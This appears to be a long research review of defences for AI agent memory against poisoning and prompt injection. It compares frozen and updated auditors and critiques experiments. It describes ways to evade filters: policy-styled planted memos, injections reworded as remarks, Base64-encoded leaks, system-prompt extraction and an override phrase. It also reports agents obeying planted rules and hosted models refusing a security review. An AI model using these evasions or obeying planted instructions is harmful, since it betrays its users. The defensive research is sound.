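Suppose one update in 1,000 is malicious or badly broken. A firm that downloads a model once has a 0.1% chance of getting a bad one. A firm that accepts an update every week for a year has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.999⁵²) of getting at least one. An honest vendor can withdraw a bad update within days, whereas a firm with a bad frozen model keeps it. But attackers who control the update channel can also block the correction.

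Defenders of updating can reply that a frozen auditor also came from a supplier. Educated Guesswork calls local models somewhat safer than hosted ones but notes that they may still behave maliciously if untrusted parties trained them. Gwern doubts that volunteers can keep self-hosted assistants secure, citing the regular supply-chain attacks on npm, a public library of software packages, and the backdoor that a contributor using the name Jia Tan planted in a widely used open-source compression tool. A firm that freezes its auditor therefore has to trust its supplier less often, but it still has to do so at least once.

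The firm could also wait a week before installing each update, so that other customers find the vendor's mistakes first, but the delay could leave it more exposed to attackers. In the exposure model, if attackers start work on each version the day it comes out, exposure rises from 28% to 64%, because they have had a week's practice by the time the firm installs it.

### Testing an auditor that keeps changing

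A test result describes only the version tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from its users. Some users protest when it refuses a request, and most of them have a legitimate reason. The assistant therefore learns to refuse less, although nobody has attacked it, and the original test results no longer reflect how it behaves.

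A memory auditor could drift in the same way. If the vendor trains it on customers' complaints about blocked entries, and most of those complaints are justified, the auditor will learn to block less. An attacker with a customer account could file complaints too. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* warns more generally that adaptive defences may introduce new vulnerabilities.

The Oxford example concerns a model whose weights change with every conversation, which the piece says is not yet happening at scale with frontier models. A vendor that issues numbered versions can test each one before release. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that developers treat each model update as a security event and check afterwards whether the old guarantees still hold.

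If each weekly version of the auditor had to pass about 4,600 tests without a failure, the number Littlewood and colleagues calculated for a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, it would need about 240,000 tests a year. Few firms that buy cardboard boxes will run that many. They could plant 100 false notes after every update, which would reveal a serious decline but not a small one. Beyond that, they would have to accept the vendor's own results.

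The Oxford piece suggests less burdensome safeguards. A regulator could require a new evaluation once a model has changed by more than a set amount from the version that passed, require logs of what the model learned after release, or replace the single approval with continuous monitoring. The piece acknowledges that none of these is fully developed. It also notes that a learning model under continuous evaluation learns from the tests too, and may learn to pass them instead of learning to be safe.

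Freezing the auditor does not solve all of this either. The old result still holds for notes like the ones in the test, but attackers write new kinds. If a frozen auditor was certified two years ago, its miss rate is known only for attacks from that time, and most firms would want to know its miss rate on this year's attacks.

### One auditor for many customers

If 1,000 firms rent the same auditor, a wording that gets past it at one firm will work at all of them. That makes such a wording more rewarding to find, so more attackers will look for one. In the exposure model, suppose ten attackers search independently, each needing 10 days on average. The first of them succeeds after one day on average, and an auditor with weekly updates is exposed to at least one attacker 86% of the time. A frozen auditor that nobody else uses might attract a single half-interested attacker who needs 100 days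 on average. It would be exposed for 73% of its first year, so the obscure frozen auditor would do better than the popular one with weekly updates.

But most firms would download one of a few well-known open models, which attackers can study for as long as they like. Different models also share many mistakes, as Kohli's panel of nine showed, so 1,000 firms with various local auditors might still approve many of the same false notes. The one real advantage of sharing a vendor's defence is that the first customer to report an attack can protect the other 999. This helps most against attackers who send everyone the same note, and does little against one who writes a note for a single firm and uses it once.

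### The case for keeping the auditor at home

The exposure model leaves out some of the reasons people favour local systems. *Local Models Within Reach* treats "local" as a new name for an old security principle that a business should keep its computers, its data and the boundary of trust somewhere it controls. A hosted auditor has to receive the memory entries it judges. For the purchasing assistant, these would include suppliers, prices and perhaps bank details, and the firm would have to trust the vendor not to misuse them.

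Varun Pratap Bhardwaj makes the fullest case for local memory in a February 2026 paper on SuperLocalMemory, his open-source memory system. Alchemic Technology's *Your AI Agent's Memory Can Be Poisoned* summarises the paper's four objections to cloud memory:

- Customers share infrastructure, so poisoned entries from one customer's agent may leak to another's.
- Entries travel over a network, where encryption does not protect them if someone has compromised the servers at the other end.
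- The provider controls the logs, so customers cannot verify for themselves who wrote an entry.
- Customers cannot export their memory and check its integrity with their own tools.

SuperLocalMemory keeps everything in a database on the user's machine. It records who created each entry and how, along with every later change. Each agent that writes to the memory starts with a trust score of 1.0. Consistent writes raise the score by 0.01, and flagged content lowers it by 0.03. If the score falls below 0.3, the system stops the agent from writing or deleting anything. In a simulated "sleeper" attack, an agent behaved well and then began planting false entries. Its score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, and the system locked it out.

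That would probably not stop the Harrow note. The score belongs to the agent that writes an entry, and here the writer is the firm's own assistant, which has behaved well and is passing on a stranger's claim. Even if something flagged the note, an agent with a score of 1.0 would need at least 24 flags at the full penalty before the system blocked it. The scores do not affect how the system ranks search results, so an entry from a barely trusted agent can rank as high as any other. The only human evaluation covered one developer and tested search quality, not security. But the record of who wrote what would help the firm trace the note afterwards, and the firm would not need a vendor's permission to read it.

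Storing an agent's memory on local hardware does not make its entries safer to act on. Trend Micro's *CISOs in a Pinch* points out that OpenClaw's local storage allows an instruction planted today to take effect weeks later. According to *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026), the operating system cannot filter such entries because saving a malicious note is the same operation on the same file as saving a true one. Filtering them requires judging what a note means, which the paper considers inherently unreliable because an attacker can always rephrase. Local systems may also escape notice. Spektion, which sells security software, observes that tools built to monitor cloud services cannot detect a local model, because nothing leaves the machine.

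Control over the auditor also reduces the risk that a hosted model will refuse the work. The developers of OpenWorker, an open-source agent, asked Claude Code and Codex to review the security of its code. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* reports that both refused, Codex after doing part of the job, and that the developers finished the review with two open models, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3. A vendor's update could likewise make a memory auditor refuse to analyse the hostile notes it is meant to read.

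Gwern favours a compromise between local and hosted models. He calls local models "particularly dangerous a temptation", mostly because people do not want to run their own servers. A model at home is also exposed to thieves and relatives, and depends on a limited electricity supply and an unreliable internet connection. He rejects ordinary cloud services too, because under the third-party doctrine in American law, people lose much of their constitutional privacy protection for information they give to a company. He therefore expects assistants to run on dedicated, tamper-proof servers in data centres. The owner would connect over an encrypted link, check cryptographic proof of what software the server is running, and periodically reinstall it to upgrade the model.

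In the LessWrong discussion of *Guardian Angels*, one commenter objects that anyone who hacked such servers could switch off people's defences or turn them against their owners. Another replies that secure hardware is hard to get right but feasible, and that competition between providers could improve it. Neither mentions that privacy weakens the argument for updating. If the server hides the firm's memory from the vendor, the vendor cannot see attacks on that memory and can learn from them only if the firm reports them. This privacy makes a hosted auditor acceptable, but learning from attacks was meant to be part of its advantage over a local one.

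### What the argument establishes

If updates break most working attacks, come faster than attackers can find new ones, and seldom do harm themselves, an updated auditor will be exposed less of the time than the same auditor frozen. This is true wherever the auditor runs, so the argument supports updating but gives little reason to prefer one host over another. A firm could run the auditor on its own hardware, accept signed updates from a vendor, and plant its 100 false notes after each update. It would lose some secrecy, because attackers could copy the auditor, and its staff would have to do the work.

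Updating does not shorten the chain of checkers. Each new version replaces the previous one without having checked it, and the firm has checked neither. The firm must also trust the vendor and its update channel. In return, it may get a last checker that fails less often, which is useful only to someone who has already decided to tolerate some error. The size of the improvement depends on the share of attacks that still work after an update and the time attackers need to find a new one, both of which experiments can estimate.

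## Experiments on memory auditors: what they catch, what they miss and what sways them

How much a firm gains from updating its auditor depends partly on how good the auditor was to begin with. Published tests report that memory auditors catch anywhere from none to all of the attacks. This range comes partly from real differences between auditors and partly from what the researchers chose to count.

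### One auditor in two settings

Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, tested the simplest kind of model auditor, which cleans up retrieved entries before the agent sees them. The agents ran on four models and worked in two settings. In one, they answered yes-or-no questions from the StrategyQA collection, and the attacker could write a few entries directly into memory. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU collection, and the attacker got entries into memory through ordinary conversation with the agent.

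With the auditor in place, the DeepSeek-V4 agent's share of wrong answers fell only from 60.2% to 54.2% on StrategyQA, but from 29.1% to 8.2% on MMLU. On those figures, the auditor looks almost useless against one attack and good against the other. The results for the other three models are less dramatic:

| Model behind the agent | StrategyQA, no auditor | StrategyQA, auditor | MMLU, no auditor | MMLU, auditor |
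|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 60.2% | 54.2% | 29.1% | 8.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.3% | 42.2% | 35.7% | 24.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 39.6% | 41.3% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| Average | 55.9% | 42.1% | 30.9% | 22.5% |

DeepSeek-V4 gained the least of the four on StrategyQA and the most on MMLU. On average, the auditor removed about a quarter of the wrong answers in both settings.

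Wrong answers are also a crude measure of an attack, because Liu and colleagues count every wrong final answer as a success for the attacker, including answers the agent would have got wrong anyway. Their other measures show a larger benefit from the auditor. With DeepSeek-V4 on StrategyQA, poisoned entries turned up in 52.3% of memory searches without the auditor and 29.5% with it. When one did turn up, it influenced the agent 71.4% of the time without the auditor and 47.6% with it. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of searches in which a poisoned entry influenced the agent. That share fell from 37% to 14%, but wrong answers fell by only six percentage points.

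One possible explanation is that the auditor also removed material the agent needed. A much cruder filter, which uses a language model to reject statistically unusual text, let poisoned entries into 44.1% of searches but left only 35.3% of answers wrong. In one example from Liu and colleagues, their own filter removed the poisoned entry, and the agent's searches returned passages about human hair and a blooming onion. The agent had to rely on general knowledge and answered correctly, but general knowledge would not tell a purchasing assistant which suppliers its firm has approved.

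Qwen3-8B did slightly worse on MMLU with the auditor than without it. Only 3.1% of the attacker's attempts to get an entry into that agent's memory had succeeded, so the auditor had little to catch. The difference may be chance, or auditing may slightly reduce performance when memory is mostly clean, as it would be for most firms' agents on most days.

An auditor has to check the channel an attack uses. Liu and colleagues also tried a monitor that reads users' requests but not the memory. On MMLU, where the attacker worked through requests, it cut successful injections into the DeepSeek-V4 agent's memory from 91.8% to 1.4%. On StrategyQA, where the attacker wrote directly to the memory, poisoned entries still turned up in 49.1% of searches. The false note about Harrow Packaging would get past this monitor too, because it came from a web page rather than a user's request.

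Liu and colleagues propose a detector, also called MIND, that compares a language model's internal state after it reads the user's question with its state after it reads a retrieved entry. The theory is that poisoned entries pull the agent away from the question. With DeepSeek-V4, MIND left 34.4% of StrategyQA answers and 7.6% of MMLU answers wrong, and it was faster than the model auditor. But Liu and colleagues trained it partly on StrategyQA runs under the same type of attack, an advantage the model auditor did not have.

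### A memo that small models pass and large ones catch

In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong (2026) set auditors a harder test. The agents could search company documents, including a memo written like an internal compliance notice. The memo led agents to copy outgoing emails to an outsider. Each agent came across it in one session, did two unrelated tasks in fresh sessions, and was then asked to draft a status email. The attack succeeded if the agent emailed the outsider. Leong ran this test 40 times on each of nine open-weight models.

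The attack succeeded in 88.6% of runs with no defence and in 88.9% when a judge model read every document before the agent saw it. The judge was a small version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It never flagged the memo in 360 runs. It gave reasons for passing harmless documents but left the reason blank when it passed the memo. Leong had set the judge to let a document through if its reply came late or made no sense, but does not think this setting alone explains the blanks.

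The judge read the same memo each time, so this is closer to one failure repeated 360 times than to 360 separate failures. A larger version of the judge, with 7 billion parameters, also passed the memo all 120 times. Its lack of false alarms means little because it flagged none of the 400 documents it read, just as a program that always answered "safe" would have done.

Leong then showed the memo to three of the large developers' models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each flagged it in all 50 trials and raised no false alarms in 50 trials with harmless documents. Those harmless trials used only ten different documents, however, and an auditor that wrongly flags one genuine policy in five would still have about an 11% chance of clearing all ten. The test also presented documents one at a time and did not have the models guard a working agent. Their prompts differed from the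 small judges' prompts, so size may not fully explain the difference in results. Still, the jump from 0 to 50 out of 50 suggests that a firm's choice of model can matter more than anything else about its auditor.

GPT-5.1's results are the most surprising. As the agent, told to find and follow company rules, it saved the memo's rule and sent email to the outsider in 10 runs out of 10. It flagged the same memo every time when it was the judge and was asked whether the document was malicious. An auditor that runs on the same model as the agent therefore need not share the agent's mistakes, provided it is asked a different question. This is somewhat reassuring for a firm that can afford only one model, at least against attackers who wrote their text to fool only the agent.

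A high test score can reveal little about how well an auditor will work on new material. One of Leong's auditors, a text classifier built from 60 examples, scored 100% on the 12 examples held back for testing but flagged the memo in none of 360 runs. The test examples came from the same small collection as the training examples, and nothing in that collection prepared the classifier for a document in formal regulatory language.

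### Why a false policy looks genuine

"Ignore your previous instructions" is suspicious no matter who wrote it, but a rule about who receives copies of emails is not, because companies often write such rules. Whether the rule is genuine depends on who wrote it and whether the firm adopted it. Neither fact is in the text, and none of the six defences in Leong's main experiment had access to them. The agents' memory tool came with an instruction to save organisational rules, so an agent that saved the memo was following instructions. Similarly, the supplier note, "Approved supplier for packaging: Harrow", would read the same if the firm had approved Harrow.

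Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a test around text of this kind. Three agents shared a memory and wrote business reports: one looked up the company's policies, another summarised them, and the last wrote the report. The team planted one document in the memory, written as a company policy, which led the agents to include customer or patient identifiers that data-protection rules told them to leave out. They did this with 70 documents, 50 for finance and 20 for health records. Three readers who did not know the study's purpose had screened most of them, and the team kept only those that seemed plausible and raised little concern.

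In an experiment by Ahad and colleagues, four safety classifiers checked each document when it was uploaded and each time an agent retrieved it, and then checked the final report. AprielGuard, which its developer trained specifically on memory poisoning, and IBM's Granite Guardian flagged nothing. Llama Guard 3 flagged 20% of the final reports, and WildGuard flagged 30% of the reports and 14% of the documents on upload. Ahad and colleagues write in their summary that all four detected nothing at 510 checkpoints, but these detailed results support that for only two. A firm that used all four would have had some warning, though mostly after the agents had written the report.

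To test whether the policy style was responsible, the team wrote five of the instructions as blunt orders, without citations or reasons. WildGuard caught four of the five on upload, so the style had helped the documents get past it. AprielGuard and Granite Guardian each missed four of the five, which weakens Ahad and colleagues' conclusion that policy framing is what gets the documents through. These two classifiers may not treat an instruction to include a customer number as a safety matter, however it is written. All four classifiers caught ten entries modelled on two older attacks, which are easier to recognise from their wording.

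Making an auditor more suspicious of policy language does not solve the problem. In this experiment, A-MemGuard, the consensus-based auditor, blocked 8 of 10 genuine regulatory documents but only half of the planted ones. It was more likely to block a real policy than a false one, so compliance staff who used it to guard their department's memory would probably soon switch it off.

Ahad and colleagues go further and call it structurally impossible to detect such documents from their content. Leong's results with large judges are evidence against so general a claim, since the judges caught a policy-style memo every time and passed ten genuine ones. Differences between the documents may explain the conflicting findings. A capable reader can notice that a rule sending every email to an outside address is odd without knowing who wrote it, but a rule that adds a customer number to a report is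 much less odd. Ahad and colleagues also tested small specialised classifiers rather than the large models that did well for Leong, so nobody has yet shown how those models would do on the harder documents. The supplier note contains nothing odd, so to catch it even a larger model would need the firm's list of approved suppliers or a record that the note came from a stranger's website.

One of the team's own defences ignores an entry's content and measures how widely it is retrieved. To influence all three agents, a planted document had to appear in three quite different kinds of search, while genuine documents never appeared in more than one. This difference separated planted from genuine documents perfectly in their tests. They tried 25 rewordings to narrow a document's reach while keeping its effect, and none did both. They accept that an attacker could instead plant several narrow documents,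 one for each agent. The check would also miss the supplier note, which only needs to appear when somebody wants boxes.

This study's measure of harm depends on a model's judgement. A word search found the forbidden identifiers in 19.5% of the agents' outputs, while a judge model, Microsoft's Phi-4, found them in 87.7%. Ahad and colleagues explain that many outputs convey an identifier without using its name. They may be right, but whether the attack usually works still depends on whether Phi-4's judgements are accurate. Researchers who test auditors with other models therefore face the same regress as the firm, because those models also need to be checked.

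### Warnings that the agent ignores

An auditor that is unsure about an entry could attach a warning to it instead of deleting it. Leong tested a simple version of this on two agents, running on GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. When either agent recalled the memo's rule, it came with a label marking the memory as sandboxed and not validated. Both agents sent the email to the outsider in all 50 runs, exactly as they had without the label.

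Setup instructions worked better for one of the agents, GPT-5.1. Leong told the agents in these instructions that memory was untrusted, that they must not act on email rules found there, and that they should write only to addresses the user had given. GPT-5.1 then sent nothing to the outsider in 50 runs, but GPT-4.1-mini still emailed the outsider in all 50. An auditor's correct verdict therefore achieves nothing if the agent doesn't act on it. A firm that wants to rely on warnings would need to test the auditor and the agent together, and test them again whenever either changed.

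Warnings that agents write for themselves have worked better. In Leong's tests, some models acted as their own write-time auditors. Claude Opus 4.5 refused to save the memo's rule in any of 10 runs. Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 sometimes saved the outsider's address, but always inside a warning about it. A later test of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 compared what each agent stored with what it did next. When the memory contained the rule as a plain instruction, the agent emailed the outsider in 11 of 17 runs. When the memory contained a warning or a note to verify the rule first, or didn't mention the address, the agent didn't email the outsider in any of the 23 runs.

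The result doesn't establish that the wording of the note made the difference. A model wary enough to write a warning in one session may also be wary three sessions later, whatever its notes contain. Leong presents the result only as an association. Swapping the notes between runs could settle whether the wording matters, and so whether designers of auditors should bother with warnings.

### Blaming the model for what the memory did

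When an agent misbehaves, a firm will naturally suspect the model and have it retrained or replaced. But if the cause is an entry in memory, the new model will read the same entry and may do the same thing. Ahad and colleagues' study is mainly about the difference between blaming the model and blaming its memory. They ran three published methods for finding which part of an AI system caused a failure on the records of 64 cases in which a planted document had caused the harm.

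Of the three methods, one blamed the model in all 64 cases, another blamed the model in 32 and the memory in 32, and the third returned "ambiguous" every time. Ahad and colleagues' summary mentions only the first result, which is the worst. The second method did best and was right half the time, slightly below the 53.5% its developers reported for ordinary failures. The records showed a forbidden identifier, no classifier alarms, and a document that read like company policy, so anyone who trusted the document would have looked elsewhere for the fault.

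With 59 of the 65 planted documents that worked, the agent running on gpt-oss-20b cited the document in its reasoning as its authority for including the identifier. The classifiers that checked the final reports were not given this reasoning. It might not have helped them, since an agent that cites a company policy and then follows it appears to be behaving well. With the other six documents, the agent included the identifier without mentioning the document, so an auditor that relied on the agent's explanations would have missed those cases even if it distrusted every policy cited in them.

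Ahad and colleagues also offer a proof that no audit of the model alone can distinguish a poisoned memory from a badly trained model, because the two can leave identical records. The proof covers auditors who only observe. An auditor who can change the memory and rerun the agent has another way to tell them apart, because a badly trained model will keep misbehaving after the suspect entry is removed.

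### Finding the entry afterwards

Ahad and colleagues tested a procedure that removes one entry at a time, starting with those the agents retrieve most often, and reruns the agents until the harm stops. It identified the planted document in 21 of the 24 attacks where the team could reproduce the harm, and it flagged no entries in 14 harmless cases. A tool that looked for suspicious content found none of the planted documents.

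In the three attacks it failed to trace, gpt-oss-20b kept including patient identifiers even after the planted document was gone. The agents saved their finished reports to the shared memory, and the model seems to have picked up the habit from the clinical vocabulary in those reports. A late audit may therefore remove the original cause but leave its effects. Auditors may also have little time to act, because in a test over 20 sessions the harm reached its full extent within the first five.

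MemAudit, which combines the same remove-and-rerun test with a check for entries that contradict their neighbours, has the best headline results of any auditor here. In one of Tan and colleagues' tests, an online shopping agent bought the attacker's chosen product in 83.3% of attempts before the audit, and in none after MemAudit deleted the entries it ranked most suspicious. In the other, a question-answering agent gave the attacker's answers 70% of the time before the audit and never afterwards. Both agents ran on GPT-4o. With DeepSeek, the question-answering attack still worked 10% of the time after the audit in the main results, although another set of results for the same share of poisoned entries gives 0%.

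The defence depended on choosing the right entries to delete. When Tan and colleagues deleted the same number at random, the attacks worked about as often as before. Both parts of the score were also necessary. On the questions, attack success was still 32% with the remove-and-rerun test alone and 46% with the contradiction check alone.

These results depend on several conditions that a firm might not meet. One is that somebody has to notice the harm first. The experiments made this easy because MemAudit checked for the attacker's own goal, either the purchase of a particular product or an answer with one of the attacker's false labels. A firm would not know that goal in advance.

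The auditor must also be able to rerun the agent in the same circumstances, once for each entry the agent retrieved. This is easy with exam questions, but testing a purchasing assistant would require a simulated supplier to avoid placing a real order on each run. If the firm had no record of which entries the assistant retrieved, it would have to repeat the search, which might return different ones.

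MemAudit also works only when poisoned entries are a small share of the memory. It stopped every attack on the GPT-4o question-answering agent when that share was 20% or less. At 25%, the attack worked 60% of the time after the audit, and at 50% it worked 90% of the time. The shopping agent's results collapsed somewhere between 15% and 24%. If memory holds 80 genuine entries, 20 false ones make up 20% and 27 make up 25%, so seven more false entries could defeat the audit. The remove-and-rerun test is already weak against entries that support one another, and once there are enough of them, the contradiction check misses them too because they agree with their neighbours. Tan and colleagues suggest that a firm in this position should restore an earlier copy of the memory or clean all of it.

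The last condition is how the combined score weights its two tests. Tan and colleagues give the remove-and-rerun test 60% of the weight and the contradiction check 40%, and with that split no attacks on the GPT-4o question-answering agent survived. When the remove-and-rerun test had 40% of the weight, 34% of attacks survived, and when it had 80%, 29% did. The perfect result at 60% is odd, given that about a third of attacks survived at the weights on either side. A firm would have to choose the weight without knowing what attack it faced, so it should probably expect results closer to those at 40% and 80%.

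*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes repairing memory before anybody is harmed, without having a model read it. It argues that model auditors are slow and costly to run all the time, and that a dormant entry is indistinguishable from ordinary text until the right request activates it. Its alternative, DREAM, works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a memory system uses to compare entries with requests. DREAM adds a little random noise to each entry's numbers and measures how stable the entry is. It gradually lowers unstable entries in the search rankings but doesn't delete them.

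The paper reports that DREAM cuts attack success by more than 95% on a medical-records agent when poisoned entries respond to a hidden trigger. For entries injected through conversation, which are closer to the supplier note, the paper claims only competitive results. The formula suggests a reason for caution. If *s* is the similarity between an entry before and after the noise, then

score = *s* + retrieval term + e^(2(*s* − 1))

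The last term is meant to measure whether the entry's meaning is coherent, but it depends only on *s*, so it adds no evidence beyond the first term. The retrieval term compares *s* with the entry's similarity to the average of the whole memory. The score doesn't measure who wrote the entry or whether it is true. The Harrow note is an ordinary sentence about packaging, so there is little reason to expect its numbers to be unusual.

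### Auditors that nobody was trying to fool

The attacks in these experiments targeted the agents rather than their auditors. Leong used one fixed memo and never revised it after a judge caught it, so the large judges' 50 out of 50 was against a memo that was not written to get past them. Liu and colleagues and Tan and colleagues took their attacks from earlier research on getting poisoned entries into an agent's memory and having the agent act on them. Ahad and colleagues came closest to attacking an auditor, because they selected documents that human readers would accept and designed them to pass the classifiers. But even they did not try to corrupt an auditor's settings, stored lessons or instructions.

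A flaw in the experiment itself can also produce a misleading zero, and Leong's work contains three examples. In an early trial, 21 large models sent nothing to the outsider in 210 runs, but only because nobody had put the memo in the document store. In a later one, a fault in the memory tool discarded the memo's rule as the agent saved it. GPT-5.1 emailed the outsider in 0 of 10 runs with the fault and in 10 of 10 without it. Finally, GPT-5.4 sent nothing in 40 runs when the user asked for a draft, but it emailed the outsider in all 20 runs when the user supplied the content and asked it to send the email.

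In each case, a useless auditor would have looked perfect, because there was no attack for it to miss. Leong found these problems and published corrections. A firm that plants 100 false notes to test its auditor could make the same mistakes without anyone noticing. It should at least run the test once with the auditor switched off, to check that the notes do harm.

None of these studies follows one auditor through successive versions. Leong's small and large judges are different models with different prompts, so the gap between them does not measure what an update would achieve. The closest evidence comes from the agents. GPT-5 sent email to the outsider in 1 run out of 10, its successor GPT-5.1 in all 10, and GPT-5.2 in 5. Leong reached the models through a hosted service and cannot rule out that the service configured them differently. But the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 is very unlikely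 to be chance, and a customer whose vendor had switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have become more vulnerable to this attack without changing anything.

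## Experiments comparing fixed and updated defences

The closest evidence on how long attackers have to search, and on whether their attacks survive an update, comes from research on two other problems: prompt injection within a single session and jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

### What an adaptive attacker does to a fixed defence

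In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven published defences against prompt injection on agents doing simulated office work, such as banking and email, in a standard test called AgentDojo. The team first tried prewritten attacks on 420 cases, then used six automated methods that tried an injection, observed what the agent did and revised the wording. For each defence, the team recorded the success rate of the most effective attack. With agents running on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% to 41.8% once the attacks could adapt. With Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also found that adaptive attacks can defeat defences that look strong against fixed ones.

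The averages over all attacks, rather than the best one, show which defences lost the most. These are the results for Qwen3-4B:

| Defence | Success of prewritten attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Spotlighting | 29.1% | 28.3% |
| DataSentinel | 23.4% | 27.9% |
| Sandwiching | 17.1% | 16.3% |
| PromptGuard | 10.3% | 27.9% |
| MELON | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | 3.5% | 12.5% |
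| PIGuard | 3.3% | 33.8% |

PIGuard, a filter trained to recognise injections, did best against the prewritten attacks, but against the adaptive ones it did no better than having no defence. One attack that got past such filters reworded an order to forward an earnings report as a remark that the morning meeting had agreed the report needed to be forwarded. The filters missed it because they had learned to spot commands, and the remark, like the note about Harrow Packaging, contained none.

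Part of the rise from 21.7% to 41.8% probably comes from the choice of cases. Adaptive attacks take a lot of resources, so the team ran them on only 40 cases, chosen because a simpler attack had already worked against the undefended agent. The best attack on the undefended agent also did better in this part of the study, at 57.5% or more compared with 46.2%. But the choice of cases cannot easily explain why PIGuard's average rose tenfold while the undefended agent's hardly changed.

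### How long each defence lasted

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer contest. The researchers put three secrets in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) of Gemini 2.5 Pro and had a second copy of Gemini try to extract them. The attacking copy made ten attempts per round. After each round, it rewrote the five most successful attempts, looked for patterns in the replies and tried strategies it had neglected. A program scored each reply from 0 to 1, with 0.30 for each secret and the rest for other text from the system prompt. Most contests ended when a reply scored 0.9 or after 500 rounds.

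| Defence | Round in which a reply first scored 0.9 or more |
|---|---|
| None | 9 |
| Screening of user messages by rules and a model | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Labels marking user messages as data | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 |
| All of these defences together | Never |
| A filter on the replies | Never |
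| All of these defences plus the filter | Never |

Short tests would have missed most of the leakage. After 25 rounds, the defence with rules at both ends of the prompt had leaked only a fragment of its instructions. Leakage scores stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round.

The reply filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Only the two configurations with this filter leaked nothing, and this held through six runs of 500 rounds. Deep and colleagues count these runs as 15,000 attempts, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

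However, the test could hardly have found a leak. The scoring program searches the replies for text from the system prompt, but the filter has already blocked the replies that contain it. A secret encoded in Base64, a common way of encoding text, would get past both. The attacker also used these scores to decide which attempts to develop, so an encoded leak would have been scored as a failure and dropped. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that the filter and the scoring both miss encoded and reworded leaks. The defence and its test therefore had a common-cause failure, which no number of extra attempts would have exposed.

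Deep and colleagues conclude that every defence relying on the model to protect itself eventually broke, which is true of each one used alone. When the team combined them without the reply filter, 23 of 5,000 attempts leaked something, but no reply scored above 0.10, and revealing a whole secret would have scored 0.30. This was a single run, but it suggests that several imperfect defences can together give fairly good protection. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing that the paper recommends.

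For the exposure model, the useful result is the number of attempts the attacker needed, which ranged from 390 to 2,770 for the five defences that failed. A program could send that many messages in a day, so weekly updates would come too late unless the vendor limited or noticed the attempts. The effort needed can also vary greatly with the model. With no added defence, GPT-5.4 gave up all its secrets within 10 rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 to reach its highest score. But each model attacked a copy of itself, so Claude may have been a worse attacker rather than a better defender.

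### Retraining on the latest attacks

He and colleagues also tested what happens when developers retrain an agent on new attacks. They trained a model to write injections that worked on the Qwen3-4B agent, then retrained the agent on safe responses to them. After retraining, kinds of attack that were not in the training succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, down from 33.3%. An adaptive attacker succeeded against the retrained agent in 40.0% of cases, down from 57.5% before retraining.

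The update had serious drawbacks. The success rate of one unseen kind of attack rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 61.9% to 49.5%. He and colleagues emphasise the attack that did better and conclude that the retraining failed to protect against unseen attacks, but their own averages show that it gave some protection.

The team blames a lack of variety. The attacking model had found two templates that worked and kept producing versions of them, so the agent learned to resist those two. In a further experiment, the team trained a fresh version of the agent in each of five phases, using the attacks from that phase. An unseen attack succeeded in 20% of cases in the first phase and 25% in the last. When the team rewarded the attacking model for finding new strategies, the figure fell from 50% to 20%. The two series ended close together, so this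 is only modest evidence for variety, but the first series shows that newer versions are not always safer.

RETA, the final method from He and colleagues, trains the agent on varied attacks and has it check that each action follows from the user's request. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it 2.9% of the time on average, and 7.5% for the most successful attack. The agent still completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks. RETA did not change during the attacks, so a fixed defence can hold up against adaptive attacks, at least for as long as these attackers kept trying. A vendor that trains its auditor on whatever attackers happen to send could do worse, especially if most of them send the same note.

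### A filter that retrains on unusual prompts

*AdaptiveGuard* proposes a filter that updates itself while in use. The filter uses GPT-2, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards, to label each prompt as safe or unsafe. It also measures how far the model's internal representation of the prompt is from the average for safe or unsafe training prompts, whichever is nearer. If that distance is greater than it was for 99% of the training prompts, the filter treats the prompt as a possible new attack. It then retrains on that single prompt, changing only a small set of added parameters.

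The experiment used ten known jailbreak methods, including role play, Base64 and translation into Zulu. Fixed filters often miss requests disguised in these ways. Llama Guard caught 72% of harmful requests in plain English but only 12% of the same requests in Base64. For each method, the researchers set aside 50 prompts for testing and fed the filter the other 50 or so one at a time. AdaptiveGuard typically reached its best catch rate after two updates, though the hardest method took 38. Llama Guard, updated in the same way, typically needed four.

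The researchers also updated a single copy of the filter on all ten attack methods in turn, and it caught every test prompt for each method. They conclude that the filter remembers old attacks, but they tested each method straight after training on it and did not report retesting the earlier ones. The tenth update could have undone the first without affecting the results. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so no attacker tried to get round the updated filter.

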